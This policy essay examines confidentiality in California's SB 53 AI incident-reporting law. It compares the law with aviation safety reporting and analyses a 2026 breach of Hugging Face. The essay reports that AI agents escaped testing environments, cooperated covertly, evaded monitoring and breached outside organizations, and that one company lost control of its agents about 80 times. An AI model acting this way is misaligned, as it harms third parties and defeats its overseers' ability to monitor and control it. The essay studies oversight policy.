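People tend to describe their mistakes more fully when they don't expect to suffer for it. Congress accepted this argument in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That law exempts companies' reports from the Freedom of Information Act and bars regulators from basing an enforcement action solely on them.

AI companies have another reason to want confidentiality, because the company that looks hardest for incidents will find the most. Suppose one developer monitors all its AI agents and reports twelve escapes from testing environments, while another monitors a tenth of its agents and reports two. The second company may have had about twenty escapes, but it would look safer if a newspaper printed the reported figures. If the first company expected such coverage, it might monitor less.

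The best-known evidence for confidential reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but many pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 the FAA handed the program to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA an account of something that went wrong. Analysts may call with questions before they remove names and other identifying details. NASA passes on urgent warnings and puts many of the anonymous accounts in a database anyone can search.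 The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, and a pilot who broke a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by filing within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

This is good evidence that people will report mistakes under the right conditions, but weaker evidence that secrecy alone is enough, because pilots also got a neutral recipient and protection from punishment. SB 53 provides neither. Cal OES may forward an incident report to the Attorney General, and nothing in the Act stops him from using it against the developer. A company's lawyers probably worry more about a lawsuit than about a newspaper story, so the public-records exemption removes only the smaller reason to write a guarded report.

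NASA's program conceals who made a mistake but publishes what happened. Under SB 53, the state knows which company had the incident, but the public might not see the company's name or any account of what happened. However, removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are so few large developers.

NASA's confidential reporting program excludes aviation accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and describes in public reports. SB 53 nearly reverses this. Its incident reports are confidential, and most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. It doesn't require developers to report most near misses to anyone, although aviation's case for confidentiality is strongest for those events.

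### Attackers and competitors

The Legislature justified the exemption mainly on public safety grounds, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies feared that even the state's confidential copies might leak. A report explaining how a model evaded its developer's monitoring could help someone who wanted another model to do the same.

That is a good reason to withhold the explanation, but the date of the incident, the company's name and the harm done rarely help an attacker. Software researchers handle a similar problem by delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A fixed delay would work less well for AI, because a weakness in one model may persist in its successors and the developer may have no reliable fix. Some passages might have to stay secret for years, but the exemption covers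 the whole report and never expires.

Developers and their trade associations also argue that disclosure would destroy the value of their investment. This argument has little force for incident reports, which need only a short description of what happened, but more for internal-use summaries. If a company's summary revealed that an unreleased model could do most of a chemist's work, rivals would learn that this was possible and might redirect their own research. Keeping that information secret becomes less valuable once the company releases the model or a competitor catches up. Commercial harm could therefore justify withholding a summary for a year or two, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding it until 2046.

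### What outsiders lose

Critics of secrecy, such as Hattingh, object that outsiders can't test what a company claims about its own safety. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff review every alert from its internal monitoring, and a confidential incident report shows that an alert went unread for nine days. Anyone with both documents can see that the company broke its promise, but the public has only the framework.

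A supporter of the Act could reply that the state has both documents. Ziosi and her co-authors defend this "trust but verify" approach in their Carnegie Endowment report. It works in principle, because an official with the full text and the necessary expertise can check a company better than many readers with a redacted version. But the Act doesn't require Cal OES to compare the documents, or even to read the internal-use summaries, and it doesn't guarantee the staff and money the approach depends on.

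Secrecy also keeps useful information from researchers and other developers. GovAI argues that current reporting rules don't reliably ensure that anyone investigates an incident independently or uses the lessons to improve safety across the industry. United's warning before the TWA crash had the same limitation. If a developer reported to Cal OES that its agents had escaped through a common type of testing software, the Act would give Cal OES no express power to send that report to other developers who use the same type of software. Cal OES could issue a general warning, and the playbook required by AB 979 may eventually give it a better way to share the details.

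Academics would lose less from confidential reporting than one might expect, at least at first. A handful of incident reports a year would be too few for much statistical work, and even NASA's huge database can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Researchers would gain more from detailed accounts of individual failures, which are also the hardest to publish safely.

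Confidentiality can also protect the government from criticism. In 2007, for example, NASA, which runs the successful reporting program, refused to give the Associated Press the results of a survey of about 24,000 pilots on safety problems. It refused partly because publication might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt them commercially. NASA's administrator later told Congress that this had been the wrong reason, and the agency released a redacted version at the end of the year.

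In California, nobody outside the government can tell whether Cal OES has received an incident report, let alone whether it responded well. Officials can fairly defend this secrecy during a live emergency, when publishing every uncertain detail could spread false alarms, but silence can spread them too. After a run of technical failures in November 2026, federal officials insisted that the failures were separate accidents, while conspiracy theories spread online and members of both parties demanded more information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. No reporting law caused that episode, so it is only weak evidence about SB 53.

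### How the public learned about the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of these arguments so far. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Politico reported that the breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The public still learned a good deal about it and similar incidents within weeks.

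| When | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Late July | OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during tests | Anthropic |
| 26 August | About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face | METR, alongside reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research |
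| Late September | OpenAI's agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | OpenAI |
| Mid-November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents about 80 times, according to the state | The Attorney General, in a lawsuit |

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by 18 August the public knew the agents had been cooperating covertly before the attack, and members of Congress were demanding action. Meta also disclosed that its models had escaped from tests.

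None of the information in the table came from a report under SB 53. The first five disclosures came from companies and from outside investigators who had OpenAI's cooperation. GovAI describes the investigations of the Hugging Face breach as limited and voluntary, and notes that they left important questions unanswered. OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, but GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation either.

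OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that companies will tell the public about serious incidents anyway, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had already said so, which made silence a poor option for OpenAI. Many losses of control have no outside victim to reveal them. The state's figure of about 80, higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly, suggests that voluntary disclosure misses a lot.

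### A narrow definition and a secret report

The public could have gone without an official account of the breach for two reasons. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to require a report, according to California officials. If OpenAI had filed one anyway, the exemption would have let Cal OES withhold it, or at least try to. Changing one rule without the other has quite different results:

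| | Reports confidential | Reports public |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow definition** | The law requires no report, as happened in July | The law requires no report, so there is nothing to publish |
| **Definition that covers the breach** | The state gets a report, and the public gets at most an anonymous entry in an annual summary | The state and the public both get a report |

For the Hugging Face breach itself, the narrow definition was the cause. Repealing the exemption in June would have made no difference in July.

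A wider definition wouldn't necessarily have helped the state much either. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, after OpenAI had told the public. With a 48-hour deadline, it would have been due on 22 July. Neither deadline would have helped in the week before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, because the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

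The officials' reading of the definition is also debatable. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents' covert cooperation arguably fits that description, since OpenAI wasn't testing them for deception. It is less clear whether they showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which the definition also requires. The developer first decides whether a report is due, and if it decides against one, the public has no document to dispute.

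The other 80 or so losses of control are a better guide to what would happen if the state changed the definition. If all of them became reportable, Cal OES would receive about 80 reports from one company, including some about incidents the company had never mentioned publicly. The exemption would then become the main reason the public didn't know about those incidents, and it would matter more as the definition widened.

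The secrecy of internal-use summaries may already be keeping something from the public. OpenAI's agents were running inside the company when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's summary for that period could have discussed the danger of such an escape. The public can't find out whether Cal OES received that warning or the summary left out a serious risk.

Even a public incident report might have disappointed readers, because the Act requires little detail. METR's voluntary account contained far more. California would have to require an investigation as well as a report to get that kind of detail reliably.

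### What the Attorney General's lawsuit could reveal

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings.

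Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, the Los Angeles Times reported. It also alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

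The public has already learned more about OpenAI's losses of control from the complaint than from any report under SB 53. The case could reveal much more, because the state can demand internal messages, test logs and monitoring records, and question employees under oath. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people, so what the company knew, and when, will be central.

Most of that evidence won't automatically become public. Documents that one side gives the other usually stay with the lawyers, often under a protective order, and become court records only when someone files them. California courts presume that such records are open. A judge can seal one only after finding that an interest such as trade secrecy overrides the public's right of access and that a narrower measure wouldn't protect that interest. OpenAI would probably ask to seal technical passages and would probably succeed with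 some, but it would have to persuade a judge, which it doesn't have to do when it redacts a framework.

A settlement could end the case before much evidence reaches the public file, but it could also require publication. When the major tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998, they agreed to put millions of pages of internal documents online, and historians and health researchers still use them. Bonta could seek a similar term for documents about OpenAI's safety failures, with dangerous details removed.

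Litigation is still a poor substitute for regular reporting. It is slow, it concerns one company, and the state chooses which facts to put in its complaint. After OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about its losses of control, the number appeared in a public complaint, and competitors that read it might decide to tell the state only what the law requires. If confidentiality makes developers more candid, disclosure through litigation is at least as worrying as disclosure through public-records requests.

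### The two auditing laws

In early September, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

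On 18 September Governor Newsom told state agencies to speed up both laws. In the recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he praised SB 53 for setting baseline requirements but also referred to AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

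The registry will list auditors for the public, but people who want to know whether a model is safe need the auditors' findings. If a verification organization gives its findings only to the developer that hired it, the state has no record for anyone to request. If the findings go to a state agency, the Public Records Act applies unless SB 813 or another law exempts them. SB 53's exemption wouldn't cover them, because they aren't among the three kinds of report it lists. The agency could still withhold genuine trade secrets.

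A verifier that reads the unredacted text could also improve the public documents without releasing secrets. It could publish a sentence confirming that every redaction in a framework was necessary, or naming those that weren't, much as METR did for Anthropic. The executive order asked for advice on requiring verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Checking a framework's accuracy is different from checking whether its redactions are justified, so a new law would have to assign the second task expressly.

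This arrangement depends on the verifier's independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. That pressure matters more when the public can't read the evidence, because readers then can't check the auditor's conclusion.

### Who would learn more under the new proposals

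The executive order also asked for recommendations on new legislation. Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield advised on them as outside experts, and Newsom presented the 85-page report in Washington on 18 November. Its most prominent proposals would let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Several less prominent proposals concern who gets information. OpenAI has also made proposals, as have Ziosi and her co-authors.

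| Proposal | What the state would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August request to amend SB 53 | More about models that could breach other organizations during training or testing | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators | Nothing it is entitled to receive | Whatever OpenAI and the evaluators publish |
| November report: wider incident reporting within 48 hours | More incidents, sooner | A larger number in the annual summary |
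| November report: protection for contractors and former employees | More tips about violations | A larger number in the Attorney General's summary |
| November report: disclosure of computing power used to automate AI development | Probably the figure | The figure, if developers must publish it and can't redact it |
| Carnegie report: sufficient information on serious incidents to government | More about serious incidents | Nothing directly |

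OpenAI published its request on 21 August, a month after it discovered its agents' role in the breach. It asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Such incidents would include "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, Constantin reports. This definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would leave out an agent that escaped its testing environment without affecting anyone else, although such an escape might be the best early warning of a worse one.

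The November report goes further and would extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control events, according to the Los Angeles Times. That phrase could include harmless escapes. However, the 48-hour deadline would leave companies little time to investigate. OpenAI took 37 days from discovering its agents' role to publish its technical report, so anything it had filed after two days would have contained little detail. Since companies don't have to amend their reports, a shorter deadline would work better if a second, fuller report were due a month or two later.

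If the proposal on computing power required developers to include the figure in a published document, they could use the redaction clause to remove it. The exact amount of computing power a company uses is one of the easier things to defend as a trade secret. A developer could instead publish a range, or give the state the exact number.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are the only item in the table mainly meant to inform the public. The evaluators will get access to models, training data and monitoring systems, and OpenAI has promised reports. According to ITPro, OpenAI said that public reporting from independent assessments gives people "a clearer view" of how labs manage risk. The reports could be more informative than anything SB 53 requires. But OpenAI made the agreements under political pressure, and California can't enforce them if that pressure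 fades.

In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors recommend that California ensure "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". The report carries weight partly because several contributors have first-hand knowledge of the system, which is also a reason to read it with some care. Tino Cuéllar, who contributed to the report, helped lead the group behind the 2025 California Report and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, has since joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that either company influenced the work.

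Requiring reports to the state first is reasonable, since officials can't act on an incident they haven't heard about. But according to published accounts, none of the proposals would let the public read an incident report. Like NASA, California could publish a short account of each incident, without the technical details, once the danger has passed. It could leave out the company's name for a near miss and include it when somebody is hurt.

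Legislators have been able to introduce new bills since 7 December. CalMatters reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". If "full" means only that developers must report more kinds of incident, the Legislature can change the definition, but letting Californians read the reports would also require amending section 22757.13(f).
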